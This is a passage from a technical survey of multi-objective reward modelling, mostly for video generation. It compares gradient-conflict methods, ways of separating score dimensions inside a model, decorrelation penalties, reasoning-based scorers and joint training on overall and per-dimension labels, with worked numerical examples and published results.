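For example, the gradients *g*₁ = (1, 0.5) and *g*₂ = (−0.8, 1) conflict because their inner product is −0.8 + 0.5 = −0.3. The squared length of *g*₂ is 1.64, so *g*₁ becomes (1, 0.5) + (0.3/1.64) × (−0.8, 1) = (0.854, 0.683). Similarly, *g*₂ becomes (−0.56, 1.12). The projected gradients add up to (0.294, 1.803), while the plain sum is (0.2, 1.5).

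The plain sum would have lowered both losses, because its inner products with *g*₁ and *g*₂ are both positive, at 0.95 and 1.34. PCGrad raises them to 1.20 and 1.57, but mainly because its update is 21% longer. The direction changes by less than two degrees, so in this case a higher learning rate would have had almost the same effect.

When gradients differ greatly in size, PCGrad can change whether both losses fall. If *g*₁ = (10, 0) and *g*₂ = (−0.5, 0.5), the plain sum is (9.5, 0.5). Its inner product with *g*₂ is −4.5, so a small step would raise the second loss. PCGrad gives (5, 5.5), which has an inner product of 0.25 with *g*₂, so both losses fall, but the first falls only about half as fast as with the plain sum.

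Yu and colleagues themselves write that conflict isn't harmful on its own. Their theory predicts a benefit when the gradients also differ in size, the loss curves sharply and the step is long enough to overshoot. They measure the similarity of two gradients' sizes by

$$\Phi = \frac{2\lVert g_1\rVert\lVert g_2\rVert}{\lVert g_1\rVert^2+\lVert g_2\rVert^2},$$

and one of their sufficient conditions is a cosine of −Φ or lower. The gradients (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 1) have a cosine of −0.21 and a Φ of 0.99, so they are far from meeting it. For (10, 0) and (−0.5, 0.5), the cosine is −0.71 and Φ is 0.14, which meets it easily.

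Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) starts from the average gradient *g*₀ and looks for a better one nearby. Among all gradients within a distance of *c*‖*g*₀‖ from *g*₀, it picks the one that gives the largest improvement to whichever dimension improves least. With *c* = 0 it is ordinary training. The solution is

$$g = g_0 + c\,\lVert g_0\rVert\,\frac{g_p}{\lVert g_p\rVert}, \qquad g_p = \sum_k p_k g_k,$$

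where the correction weights *p_k* are at least 0, add up to 1 and come from a small optimization problem with one variable per dimension.

For the gradients (1, 0.5) and (−0.8, 1), the average is (0.1, 0.75), which lowers the losses at rates of 0.475 and 0.67. With *c* = 0.4, CAGrad gives (0.277, 0.996), and both losses fall at a rate of 0.775. Again, part of the gain comes from CAGrad's longer step.

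### What balancing achieved in a video reward model

Wang and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the losses in their five-score video model. The table shows Spearman correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Weights | Visual quality | Temporal consistency | Dynamic degree | Text alignment | Factual consistency | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 81.16 | 73.55 | 57.08 | 50.61 | 78.91 | 68.26 |
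| Uncertainty | 81.47 | 74.15 | 56.70 | 49.60 | 79.15 | 68.21 |
| Random | 82.05 | 73.63 | 56.80 | 48.80 | 78.58 | 67.97 |

Neither alternative beat equal weights on average. The differences were also small compared with the variation across three training runs, which had a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 points per dimension.

Text alignment may be an exception, as it lost 1.0 point with uncertainty weighting and 1.8 with random weighting. Uncertainty weighting gives less weight to dimensions that the model predicts badly, but this probably doesn't explain the 1.0-point loss, because random weighting has no such bias and did worse.

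The team couldn't test PCGrad because it didn't fit in GPU memory. Ordinary training needs only the gradient of the summed loss, but PCGrad needs a separate gradient for each of the five dimensions. With 8 billion parameters at two bytes per number, each gradient takes 16 gigabytes, so five take 80 gigabytes, on top of the memory for the model and the optimizer.

To save memory, *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) divides the parameters into blocks and resolves conflicts one block at a time, so it never stores a complete gradient for each language. Comparing gradients only in the last layer also saves memory. In a multi-dimensional reward model, that layer has to be the last shared one, because gradients in the separate heads never conflict.

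PCGrad might not have helped anyway. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared plain summed losses with several balancing methods, including PCGrad and random weighting. The tests included recognizing two overlapping digits, predicting 40 yes/no labels for faces, and reinforcement learning. No method consistently beat the plain sum once all of them had standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early. Kurin and colleagues suggest that many balancing methods work partly by reducing overfitting, which other techniques can do with less computation.

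Later findings are mostly similar. *AutoScale* cites several large comparisons in which fixed weights did at least as well as more complex methods. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* reports similar results from its own experiments, and notes the criticism that earlier gains from complex methods came from comparisons with badly tuned baselines. None of these comparisons used a video reward model, so Wang and colleagues' result is the most direct evidence. However, it covers one dataset and only two alternatives to equal weights.

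### Why generators have more to gain

Some of the best results for conflict-averse methods come from training generators, where conflict is harder to avoid. A reward model has a separate score for each dimension, but a generator trained with DPO has only one implicit reward per output. If A wins on one objective and B wins on another, one loss raises the probability of A relative to B and the other lowers it. The two gradients are multiples of the same vector with opposite signs, so their cosine on that pair is exactly −1. This is equivalent to having identical heads in the earlier formula, with no way for them to become different.

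*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a version of CAGrad, called RACO, in this setting. RACO replaces the average gradient with one weighted by the user's priorities *w_k* and caps each correction weight *p_k* at *w_k*. Without the cap, CAGrad can put most of its correction on an objective that the user cares little about. If the user's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, RACO reduces the 0.7 to 0.2.

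In one experiment, language models were trained to write summaries that were both good and short. The better summary was also the longer one in 60% of the 92,858 training pairs. RACO gave better trade-offs between quality and conciseness than DPO with a weighted sum of losses in both models tested. With 80% of the weight on quality, RACO was the only method that also improved conciseness in the Llama model.

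The results on helpfulness and harmlessness are less clear. An AI judge preferred RACO to weighted DPO in 10 of 12 combinations of model and weights, with win rates from 48% to 70%. The reported percentages are all consistent with a test set of 83 prompts, which would give each percentage a standard error of about 5 points. RACO also has an extra setting, *c*, which was tuned for each model family.

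*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) addresses differences in gradient size. It starts from multiple-gradient descent, which chooses weights that add up to 1 and make the combined gradient as short as possible. The resulting update lowers every loss if any direction can, but the smallest gradient dominates it. For gradients of (10, 0) and (0, 1), the weights are about 0.01 and 0.99, and the combined gradient is about (0.099, 0.99). An objective that is nearly optimized has a small gradient, so it would dominate the update.

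Their method, GAPO, divides each gradient by its length before choosing the weights, which makes both weights 0.5 in this example. A second version divides by the squared length, which favours the larger gradient. The table shows scores (higher is better) for a 7-billion-parameter chat model on one of their two test sets.

| Training | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness reward only | 9.52 | −11.77 |
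| Harmlessness reward only | −7.21 | 13.05 |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 7.34 | 5.94 |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 |
| GAPO, divided by squared length | 7.67 | 6.81 |

Both versions of GAPO beat ordinary multiple-gradient descent on both objectives. GAPO and multiple-gradient descent both look for a direction that improves every objective, so the gain must come from GAPO's rescaling of the gradients. Li and colleagues saved memory by using only the gradients of the model's last layer.

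*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (Lu and Jiang, 2026) is a broader comparison with less encouraging results. Lu and Jiang used reinforcement learning to train language models for accuracy, conciseness and clarity on mathematics problems. They tested nine existing ways of combining objectives, four of which work on gradients, and one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs, accuracy fell well below its peak while another objective improved, and 18 of those 19 runs used one of two Qwen2.5 models. On one of these models, accuracy fell 42 percentage points from its peak with multiple-gradient descent, compared with 14 with a fixed weighted sum.

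This happened even when the gradients didn't strongly conflict. Lu and Jiang show that a small update improves an objective if outputs with a higher combined score also tend to score higher on that objective. If conciseness and clarity determine most of the combined score, accuracy may correlate only weakly with that score and stop improving.

Their own method, COVER, raises an objective's weight when this relationship becomes too weak, without computing separate gradients. In its best setting, it reduced the fall in accuracy from 14.9 to 10.1 points and raised final accuracy from 35.8% to 43.5%. By then accuracy had 74% of the total weight, and the answers were less concise. COVER also failed to prevent a collapse in a summarization task.

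To check that the objectives were interfering, Lu and Jiang trained a model on accuracy alone. It finished at 53.5%, compared with 35.9% for the model trained on all three objectives with fixed weights. The same check would work for a reward model. If a model trained only on text-alignment labels predicts text alignment clearly better than one trained on every dimension, the other dimensions are interfering with text alignment, and the developer has a reason to try different weights or share fewer parameters.

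## How far to separate the dimensions inside the model

If the dimensions interfere with each other in a shared backbone, one remedy is to share less of the model. Interference can occur during training, when a label on one dimension changes parameters that the others use, or during scoring, when information that should count towards only one score reaches another. Some designs prevent only one of these.

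The table lists the main options, from most to least shared.

| Design | Extra cost | What can still pass between dimensions | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| One final token with an output per dimension | Almost none | Everything in the shared features | Every dimension should take the prompt into account |
| One final token with a deeper head per dimension | Under 1% more parameters | The same features, though each head can combine them differently | The scores differ in scale or in how they depend on the features |
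| One token per dimension | A few extra tokens per video | Training signals, and anything earlier in the input | Some dimensions shouldn't depend on the prompt |
| Experts weighted by a router | Small if the experts share features, larger if each has its own encoder | The shared features and the router's weights | There are many criteria and each prompt needs only a few |
| One model per dimension | Memory and computation multiply by the number of dimensions | Only errors in the labels or in a common pretrained model | The dimensions need different inputs, and each has enough labels |

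### One token, several heads

Three linear heads on the last token are equivalent to one linear layer with three outputs, so a separate head per dimension only makes a difference if each head has its own hidden layers. A linear head can only add up features. If one feature tracks red objects and another tracks fences, a linear head gives partial credit for a red car with no fence, while a head with a hidden layer can give credit only when both features are present. Three heads the size of the one in *OR Else* would add only about 0.3% to the size of its backbone.

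Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, compared separate heads with a single shared one. The heads were in a critic, which predicts the reward a finished image will get from a half-finished version, rather than in a reward model. These predictions help reinforcement learning credit the right steps. They trained an image generator on three automatic rewards at once, either with a separate head for each reward or with one head that predicted a single number for all three. The table shows the rewards the trained generator reached.

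| Critic | CLIP | HPSv2.1 | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate heads | 0.2896 | 0.3441 | 0.4986 |
| One shared head | 0.2804 | 0.3138 | 0.4238 |

Separate heads did better on all three rewards, improving CLIP by 3%, HPSv2.1 by 10% and GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects are present and correctly arranged, by 18%. Some gain is unsurprising, because a single number can't match three targets with different scales. The result supports giving each reward its own output, as every multi-dimensional reward model with heads already does, but it doesn't show whether those outputs also need separate tokens or backbones. The critic also learned from automatic scores, so the experiment didn't include the noise of human labels.

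### Context leakage and VideoReward's remedy

The last token comes after both the video and the prompt, so its features mix information from the two. Liu and colleagues point out that the same video can then get different visual-quality scores with different prompts, which they call context leakage. For example, video A from the dog-and-fence pair might get a lower visual-quality score with the prompt "a dog jumps over a red fence" than with "a dog jumps over a blue fence".

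VideoReward prevents this through the order of its input. In a causal language model, a token's features depend only on that token and the ones before it. The input therefore has this order:

1. The video comes first, followed by the definition of visual quality and a special visual-quality token.
2. The definition of motion quality comes next, followed by a motion-quality token.
3. Only then come the definition of text alignment, the prompt and a text-alignment token.
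4. The model processes the whole sequence in one pass, and a shared linear layer turns the final features of each special token into that dimension's score.

The prompt comes after the visual and motion tokens, so the model calculates those two scores without it. Changing "red" to "blue" in the prompt therefore can't affect either score, whatever the model has learned.

The protection works in only one direction. The motion token comes after the visual token and can use its features, and the text token can use both, so a sharp video could still score too high on text alignment. The instructions tell the model to keep the three evaluations independent, but the architecture doesn't enforce this.

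Separate tokens also leave the training signals mixed. Text labels still update the backbone that computes the visual features. If the shared linear layer has a single output, the dimensions even share a head. Each score is then *s_k* = *w* · *h_k*, where *h_k* holds the features of dimension *k*'s token, and the gradient for the head is

$$\nabla_w L = \sum_k \lambda_k\,\delta_k\,h_k.$$

A label about the fence then directly changes the weights that produce the visual score, which can't happen when each dimension has its own linear head.

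Hiding the prompt also has a drawback. A still video is correct for the prompt "a sleeping dog", but the motion score can't reflect that because the motion token has no access to the prompt. This input order would therefore not work with guidelines that asked annotators to judge the amount of movement against the prompt. The same problem affects strange but requested content, such as the giraffe in a lifeguard outfit, because VideoReward counts abnormal bodies and nonsensical settings against visual quality.

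### What separate tokens changed

Liu and colleagues compared two versions of their model, both trained with the loss that includes ties. One computed every score from the last token, and the other computed them from separate tokens. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Score | Ties counted: last token | Ties counted: separate tokens | Ties excluded: last token | Ties excluded: separate tokens |
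|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 60.52 | 59.68 | 76.31 | 75.66 |
| Motion quality | 64.64 | 66.03 | 72.40 | 74.70 |
| Text alignment | 53.55 | 53.80 | 72.12 | 72.20 |
| Overall | 61.50 | 61.26 | 73.39 | 73.59 |
| Overall, GenAI-Bench | 48.27 | 49.41 | 70.89 | 72.89 |

Accuracy without ties rose by 2.3 points on motion quality, fell by 0.65 on visual quality, and barely changed on text alignment and the overall score. About 10,800 motion pairs have a winner, so each accuracy figure has a standard error of about 0.4 points. The motion gain is probably not due to chance in the choice of test pairs, although a second training run might give a different gain. The drop in visual quality is small enough to be noise.

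If leakage from the prompt had been the main problem, visual quality should have improved as well, because its token also lost access to the prompt. Motion may have improved simply because it got its own token, whose features were no longer shared with two other scores. The GenAI-Bench result also supports this explanation. Liu and colleagues used only the text-alignment score on that benchmark, and the text token has access to the prompt in both versions, so hiding the prompt can't directly explain the 2-point gain. That gain is less certain, however, because the benchmark has fewer than 1,900 pairs. A third version with separate tokens all placed after the prompt would show how much of the difference is due to their position.

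The lower visual accuracy may also come from errors in the labels. The annotators saw the prompt along with the videos, and some may have marked down a video's visual quality because it didn't match the prompt. A model that can see the prompt can learn to make the same mistake and score better on labels that contain it.

Accuracy also can't detect leakage from the prompt that shifts both scores in a test pair equally. Both videos in a pair come from the same prompt, so if that prompt raises both visual scores by 0.5, the margin doesn't change. The error matters when a developer compares videos across prompts, for instance to discard every training video below a fixed visual score.

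### Experts and routers

A mixture of experts computes several intermediate results and uses a small network, the router, to weight them. In *MJ-VIDEO*, Tong, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a video reward model of this kind with 2 billion parameters. It scores 28 criteria grouped into five aspects: alignment, safety, fineness of detail, coherence and consistency, and bias and fairness. They argue that the right weights depend on the request, with coherence mattering more for sports videos and safety more for cartoons.

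The overall score is

$$S = \sum_{i=1}^{5} a_i(h) \sum_{t \in U_i} b_t(h)\, f_t(h),$$

where *U_i* is the set of criteria in aspect *i*, *f_t* is the raw score on criterion *t*, and *b_t* and *a_i* are the router's weights for criteria and aspects. The *b_t* within each aspect add up to 1, as do the five *a_i*. Every part of the formula uses the same *h*, the features of the last token. The "experts" are therefore closer to heads with adjustable weights than to separate networks, and context leakage can reach all 28 criteria.

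The router can also make the overall score inconsistent, because *h* depends on the video as well as the prompt. Suppose one video scores 4 on fineness and 2 on alignment, and another scores 5 and 3. If the router gives the first video weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and the second 0.2 and 0.8, their totals are 3.8 and 3.4, so the first video ranks higher despite being worse on both dimensions. A router that took only the prompt as input would avoid this by giving both videos the same weights.

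Tong and colleagues report that the full model beat a version without the criteria layer by 12.45% on preferences within each aspect. It also beat a version without the aspect layer by an average of 5.45% on overall preferences across three benchmarks. But the simpler versions predicted only aspect scores or only an overall score, so the gain could come from training on finer labels rather than the routing. A plain linear layer with 28 outputs would be a fairer comparison.

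*PrefMoE* (2026), a reward model for control tasks, separates its experts further. They share the first layers, which process states and actions separately, but each expert has its own network for combining the two. This may help when labels come from people who judge by different standards. But no expert is assigned to a named dimension, so a developer couldn't use one as a motion-quality score.

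### One model per dimension

Separate models remove the interference in training completely. They also let a developer give each model a different input, so the developer can prevent a model from using certain information by leaving it out.

*LongCat-Video Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2025) describes a video generator with 13.6 billion parameters trained against specialized reward models for visual quality, motion quality and text alignment. The team built the motion model by training Liu and colleagues' reward model further on the team's own labels. The motion model's scores had favoured certain colours, so the team converted all the model's input videos to grayscale, both in training and in use. The text-alignment model also starts from Liu and colleagues' model but takes colour video, because it has to check details such as whether a fence is red.

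The team reports that loss on held-out videos started to rise later with grayscale than with colour, which suggests less overfitting. This is weaker evidence than a comparison of accuracy would be, but the method takes few resources and is easy to copy. Grayscale can't remove every visual cue, since sharpness and contrast remain in the motion model's input.

For visual quality, the team used HPSv3, an image scorer that requires a prompt. They gave it the same prompt, "A high-quality image", for every frame and averaged the scores. This prevents context leakage when the developer can't change the model's input order. But they combined this score with a second HPSv3 score that uses the video's caption and averages the best 30% of frames. So even with separate models, the visual reward can still fall when the fence is the wrong colour, because it also measures how well the video matches its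 caption.

Meta similarly trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for Llama 2, its 2023 family of chat models, because the two qualities sometimes trade off and a single model may struggle to do well on both. The case for separate models may be weaker with today's larger backbones, since *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* found that larger models were less sensitive to mixed labels.

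The main drawbacks of separate models are that they need more memory and computation and can't learn from each other's labels. VideoReward's backbone has 2 billion parameters, which take up 4 gigabytes at two bytes each. Three copies would need 12 gigabytes, and each would have to process the video. If only a few thousand videos have motion labels, a shared backbone that has learned about movement from text-alignment labels might predict motion quality better than a separate model.

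### When forcing scores apart is a mistake

The designs so far control which inputs or parameters each score uses, but the scores can still be correlated. A stronger approach is to penalize that correlation. *ODIN* (2024) used this approach because chatbots often learned to write longer answers that were no better, since reward models scored longer answers higher. It trained two heads on ordinary preference labels, a length head trained to follow the answer's length and a quality head trained to be uncorrelated with it. It then discarded the length head and trained the chatbot on the quality head.

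This works well if length really has little to do with quality. If the two are related, the penalty removes part of what the score should measure. Suppose that true quality has a correlation of *r* with length. A score that is uncorrelated with length can then have a correlation with true quality of at most

$$\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

In the HelpSteer2 ratings, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.06 with verbosity and 0.94 with correctness. A helpfulness score that was uncorrelated with verbosity could still reach a correlation of 0.998 with the helpfulness ratings, so penalizing correlation between those two scores would do almost no harm. If the helpfulness score had to be uncorrelated with correctness instead, it could reach only 0.34, because correct answers are usually more helpful.

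The loss would be smaller in the earlier example of four videos from an old and a new generator, where visual quality and text alignment had a correlation of 0.6. A text-alignment score that had to be uncorrelated with visual quality could have a correlation of at most 0.8 with true text alignment, because it would lose some of the credit that the newer generator's videos deserve. A penalty on correlation therefore makes sense for something that shouldn't count at all, such as length, but usually not for two qualities that people value. A safer way to stop a score from using the wrong evidence is to hide that evidence, as VideoReward does with the prompt.

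### Does written reasoning keep the dimensions apart?

Many recent reward models, such as *VideoScore2* (2025), write out an assessment before giving a score. The judge in *RoboAlign-R1* (2026), which scores predicted videos of robots, checks the robot's motion, the target object, physical contact, coherence over time and the final state in turn. In principle, this could help a model consider each dimension on its own evidence.

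However, reasoning also creates new ways for dimensions to affect each other, because each word a language model writes can depend on everything before it. In a sample assessment from *VR-Thinker* (2025), which compares two videos of an orangutan and her baby, the model judges one video better on motion quality, visual quality and alignment in a single sentence. That judgment may be correct, but it could also reflect a halo effect.

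Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) use a more structured method in *Plan-and-Verify Video Reward Reasoning with Spatio-Temporal Scene Graph Grounding*. Their model lists the objects in a video and how they relate over time, splits the prompt into separate claims, and marks each claim as supported, partially supported or contradicted. It uses these results to score text alignment, then assesses visual, temporal and physical quality in the same generated text.

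Kim and colleagues describe quality as independent of the prompt, but their model assesses alignment before quality, the reverse of VideoReward's order. For video A, the model would write that the red fence is missing before assessing how sharp the picture is. The training data do little to link the two judgments, because a larger model wrote the example quality assessments separately from the alignment reasoning. However, the architecture still allows the missing fence to affect the sharpness assessment.

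They also trained versions with less reasoning. The first three columns of the table give the percentage of exact scores on 500 videos. Each test in the last column uses two videos and two prompts that differ only in timing, such as the order of events, and the model succeeds only if it prefers the right video for each prompt.

| Reasoning before the score | Visual | Physical | Alignment | Timing |
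|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 34.0 | 45.4 | 20.2 |
| Free-form | 39.8 | 35.2 | 35.6 | 25.6 |
| Claim by claim | 42.8 | 31.8 | 39.2 | 30.5 |
| Claim by claim, with list of objects | 43.6 | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.4 |

The version without reasoning was the most accurate on alignment, by more than 5 points, even though the method was designed to improve alignment. Kim and colleagues think that splitting a static scene into too many claims adds errors. Reasoning clearly helped on timing, though. Independent guesses would succeed 25% of the time, and a model that preferred the same video regardless of the prompt would never succeed, so reasoning seems to make the score respond more to the prompt. This is an improvement for text alignment, but the experiment doesn't measure whether the quality scores also became more responsive, which would be context leakage.

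Reasoning also takes time. The full model takes 1.35 seconds per video and writes about 1,090 tokens, compared with 0.77 seconds and 420 tokens for VideoScore2.

*Think, then Score* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents DeScore, which separates the reasoning from the score but doesn't separate the dimensions. The model writes an assessment with sub-scores for five parts of text alignment (objects, movement, environment, style and camera work). A special token then attends to the video, the prompt and the assessment, and a head turns the token's features into one score. During training, the developers randomly hide the assessment so that the score can't rely on it alone. This makes the score less dependent on mistakes in the reasoning, but the five sub-dimensions are still combined in one token.

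*RewardVerse* goes furthest in separating the dimensions. It handles one dimension per query, so its assessment of text alignment never appears in the input for visual quality. For each query, the model first writes a rubric, a weighted list of criteria, without seeing the video. It then scores the video on each criterion by taking the average of the ratings 1 to 5, weighted by the probability it gives to each:

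$$c = \sum_{v=1}^{5} v\,P(v).$$

In a test on 240 videos with a 7-billion-parameter model, adding a rubric to this scoring method raised the standard deviation of the scores from 0.258 to 0.471. The wider spread makes videos easier to tell apart, but it doesn't show that less information leaks between dimensions. The rubric also depends on the video's prompt, even for visual quality, so two prompts can produce different criteria for the same video. This is useful for the giraffe in a lifeguard outfit, where the criteria should allow for an unusual scene, but it causes leakage if visual quality is supposed to mean the same thing for every prompt.

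We don't have a direct test of whether written reasoning reduces context leakage. A developer who wants both reasoning and a guarantee against leakage could have the model write its visual and motion assessments and give both scores before the prompt appears in the input.

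## Training on overall and per-dimension labels together

Per-dimension training needs labels on every dimension, which are much scarcer than overall labels. HelpSteer2, one of the few large sets of attribute ratings made by people, covers about 20,000 chatbot answers, while public collections of overall comparisons contain hundreds of thousands of pairs. For video, *VR-Thinker* used VideoReward's dataset and two much smaller ones with per-dimension preferences, which have 8,700 and 2,600 examples. *VR-Thinker* rewards its model for matching both per-dimension and overall preferences, and describes using both as crucial.

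An overall label doesn't show which dimension decided it, but it might still teach the backbone features that every dimension can use.

### One backbone with two kinds of head

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, test this idea on language models with a method called SMORM. One linear head gives an overall score, *s_o*, and learns from comparisons. A second linear layer gives a score *s_k* for each attribute, the usual word for a dimension in language work, and learns from ratings *z_k*. The loss adds the two parts:

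$$L = -\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\big[\log\sigma\big(s_o(A)-s_o(B)\big)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{ratings}}\Big[\sum_k (s_k - z_k)^2\Big],$$

where A is the preferred answer in each pair. Each part needs only its own labels, so the two datasets don't have to share any prompts or answers. After training, a developer can use the overall head, the mean of the attribute scores, or the average of the two.

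If this were a video model and a rater labelled the dog-and-fence pair "A wins", the label would train the overall head. It could change the text-alignment score only by changing the backbone.

By default, the overall and attribute parts of the loss have the same weight. Zhang and colleagues also tried weights of 0.01, 0.1 and 10 on the attribute part. At 0.01, the attribute scores were slightly worse than those of a model trained on attributes alone, and at 10, the overall head was slightly worse than one trained on comparisons alone. At 0.1 and the default of 1, joint training improved both the attribute scores and the overall head compared with training each alone.

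### What joint training improved

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench. The larger dataset combines 400,000 comparisons with UltraFeedback, a set of 240,000 answers rated by a GPT model. The smaller dataset combines 40,000 comparisons with HelpSteer2. "Alone" means the model was trained on only one kind of label.

| Backbone and data | Overall head, alone | Overall head, joint | Attribute mean, alone | Attribute mean, joint |
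|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, larger | 68.2 | 72.8 | 50.6 | 63.6 |
| Gemma 2B, smaller | 64.2 | 71.0 | 55.8 | 65.4 |
| Mistral 7B, larger | 76.3 | 79.8 | 76.3 | 80.7 |
| Mistral 7B, smaller | 68.5 | 77.8 | 66.0 | 79.9 |

Joint training helped in every row. The overall head gained more when it had fewer comparisons, which makes sense if attribute ratings partly make up for missing comparisons. The attribute mean of 50.6 in the first row is about chance, so that gain started from a model that had learned almost nothing useful for this test.

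The joint models were also trained on more text than the models trained alone, and Zhang and colleagues took the overall-only results from an earlier paper, so the table may overstate the benefit of attribute labels. To address the difference in text, they ran a smaller experiment using only the HelpSteer2 answers that also appeared in the comparison data, so the attribute ratings added labels but no new text. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, the overall head's score still rose from 65.8 to 69.6.

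The attribute scores can also improve without new human judgments. When the team converted the attribute ratings into comparisons and trained on both the ratings and the comparisons, the mean attribute score rose by about 6 points on each of two datasets. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the pairwise loss rather than additional labels. But both models started near chance, so a stronger model might gain less.

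The weakest results are on Chat Hard, the RewardBench category in which both answers are fairly good. With the larger dataset, joint training lowered the attribute mean there from 50.0 to 48.3 for Gemma and from 65.1 to 61.0 for Mistral. Comparisons between similar outputs matter most when a reward model is used to train a generator that is already good.

### Did each attribute score get better?

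RewardBench can't show whether the attribute scores keep their separate meanings, because it tests whether their mean predicts which answer is better overall. If the overall labels pushed every attribute score towards general quality, the mean would become a better predictor, but the separate scores would lose some of their meaning.

Zhang and colleagues report results on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of the better answer. The table shows the better answer's average normalized margin, first for a model trained on HelpSteer2 alone and then for the joint model.

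| The better answer is | Correctness | Complexity | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| More detailed | −0.32, then 0.43 | 0.90, then 0.26 | 0.05, then −0.30 |
| Similar in style | 0.00, then 0.43 | 0.17, then −0.02 | 0.00, then 0.01 |
| More concise | 0.32, then 0.44 | −0.56, then −0.30 | 0.05, then 0.33 |

The correctness score clearly improved after joint training. It is now higher for the better answer by about the same margin whatever the style, whereas the first model scored the worse answer higher when the better one was longer. This doesn't rule out that the score now measures overall quality instead of correctness, because the better answer on RM-Bench is usually the correct one.

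The joint model's verbosity scores look wrong. A more detailed answer should score higher on verbosity, but the model's margin is negative when the better answer is detailed and positive when it is concise. Either the paper reports this attribute with its sign reversed, or the model has learned to give short answers higher verbosity scores. Comparing each attribute's scores with held-out human ratings of that attribute would show which explanation is right.

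### Two separate models averaged together

A developer could avoid interference by training an overall model and an attribute model separately and averaging their scores. Zhang and colleagues tested this in best-of-n sampling with Gemma 2B. They trained the models on prompts from one source, used them to select among up to 405 answers to prompts from another source, and scored the selected answers with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as a proxy for human judgment. Averaging the two models' scores led to worse selections than using the overall model alone.

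They blame the weak attribute model, which lowered the average. This is plausible because attribute models of this size scored close to chance on RewardBench. However, answers improved steadily when the same pair of models served as the reward in reinforcement learning, so averaging separate models isn't always harmful.

The jointly trained model did better than the separate pair in both tests, and its overall head alone did about as well as the average of its overall and attribute scores. In another test, on 500 prompts, GPT-4o compared a chatbot trained against the joint model's overall head with one trained against an ordinary overall model. It preferred the first 75.7% of the time and the second 23.8% of the time. A developer who only needs one score can therefore train with attribute labels and ignore the attribute scores afterwards.

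The attribute scores are still useful for diagnosis. During reinforcement learning against the ordinary overall model, the chatbot's scores rose only for complexity and verbosity, and fell for helpfulness, correctness and coherence. When a second chatbot was trained against the joint model's overall head, all five scores rose. But the joint model produced the attribute scores for both chatbots, using the same backbone as the reward that the second chatbot was trained to raise, so the comparison favours the joint model.

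### What a high overall score guarantees

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a high overall score implies a minimum average attribute score. If $\bar s$ is the mean of the *K* attribute scores, then for every answer

$$\bar s \ge c\, s_o - \varepsilon, \qquad c = \frac{\sum_k \alpha_k}{K D},$$

where *D* is a positive constant and ε is an error term. They define α_k with matrices, but it has a simple meaning. It is the average margin on attribute *k* between the preferred and the rejected answer, as scored by the attribute head across the comparison data.

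The main assumption is that the α_k sum to at least zero, which means that preferred answers must not be worse on the attributes in total. This is reasonable for HelpSteer2, where every other attribute correlates positively with helpfulness. It's easy to check by running the attribute head on the comparison pairs and averaging the margins.

But the assumption allows some of the α_k to be negative. Suppose a video model has two dimensions, and each extra point of overall score comes with 1.5 more points of visual quality and 0.5 fewer points of text alignment. The mean then rises by (1.5 − 0.5)/2 = 0.5, so *c* is 0.5. Ignoring ε, a generator that improves its overall score does this:

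| Overall score | Visual quality | Text alignment | Mean | Guaranteed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 6 | −2 | 2 | 2 |

The guarantee holds in every row even though text alignment keeps falling, because the theorem applies to the average and doesn't determine what happens when dimensions conflict. The same argument would protect text alignment only if its own α were positive. A developer should therefore check each dimension's average margin separately, since a negative margin means the overall labels tend to favour outputs that are worse on that dimension.

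Even for the average, the guarantee may be weak, because ε depends on how much the attribute scores vary in ways that the overall score doesn't capture, and nothing keeps it small. With *c* = 0.5 and ε = 1, an answer with an overall score of 4 has a mean of at least 1, and an answer with an overall score of 2 has a mean of at least 0, so the second answer could still have the higher mean. The proof also treats the features as fixed, so it would apply just as well to two heads fitted separately on a frozen backbone. It therefore can't explain why training the backbone on both kinds of label helps.

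According to a second theorem, joint training with enough data lowers the squared error of both kinds of score, because every additional label carries information about the shared parameters. The proof squares the overlap between an attribute's gradient and the overall score's gradient, so an attribute that opposes overall preference would help as much as one that agrees with it. This can be true if the backbone can fit all the labels at once, which the theorem effectively assumes by setting the model's systematic error to zero. In practice, interference comes largely from limited capacity and training time, which the theorem leaves out.

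### Putting the overall label on the sum

*ReWorld* (2026), a reward model for embodied video generation, combines the labels without a separate overall head. It has four heads, each with its own loss, and applies an additional Bradley–Terry loss to the weighted sum of their scores:

$$L = \beta L_{\text{dimensions}} + (1-\beta) L_{\text{overall}}.$$

The purpose is to put the scores on comparable scales. If physics scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.2 and task scores from 1 to 5, the sum would depend almost entirely on the task scores.

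The overall loss probably helps with this, but it doesn't directly compare the ranges of the heads' scores. Any set of heads whose sum predicts the overall choices will have a low overall loss. If raters mostly cared about the task, the physics scores could stay small, and their scale would then reflect how much physics mattered to those raters.

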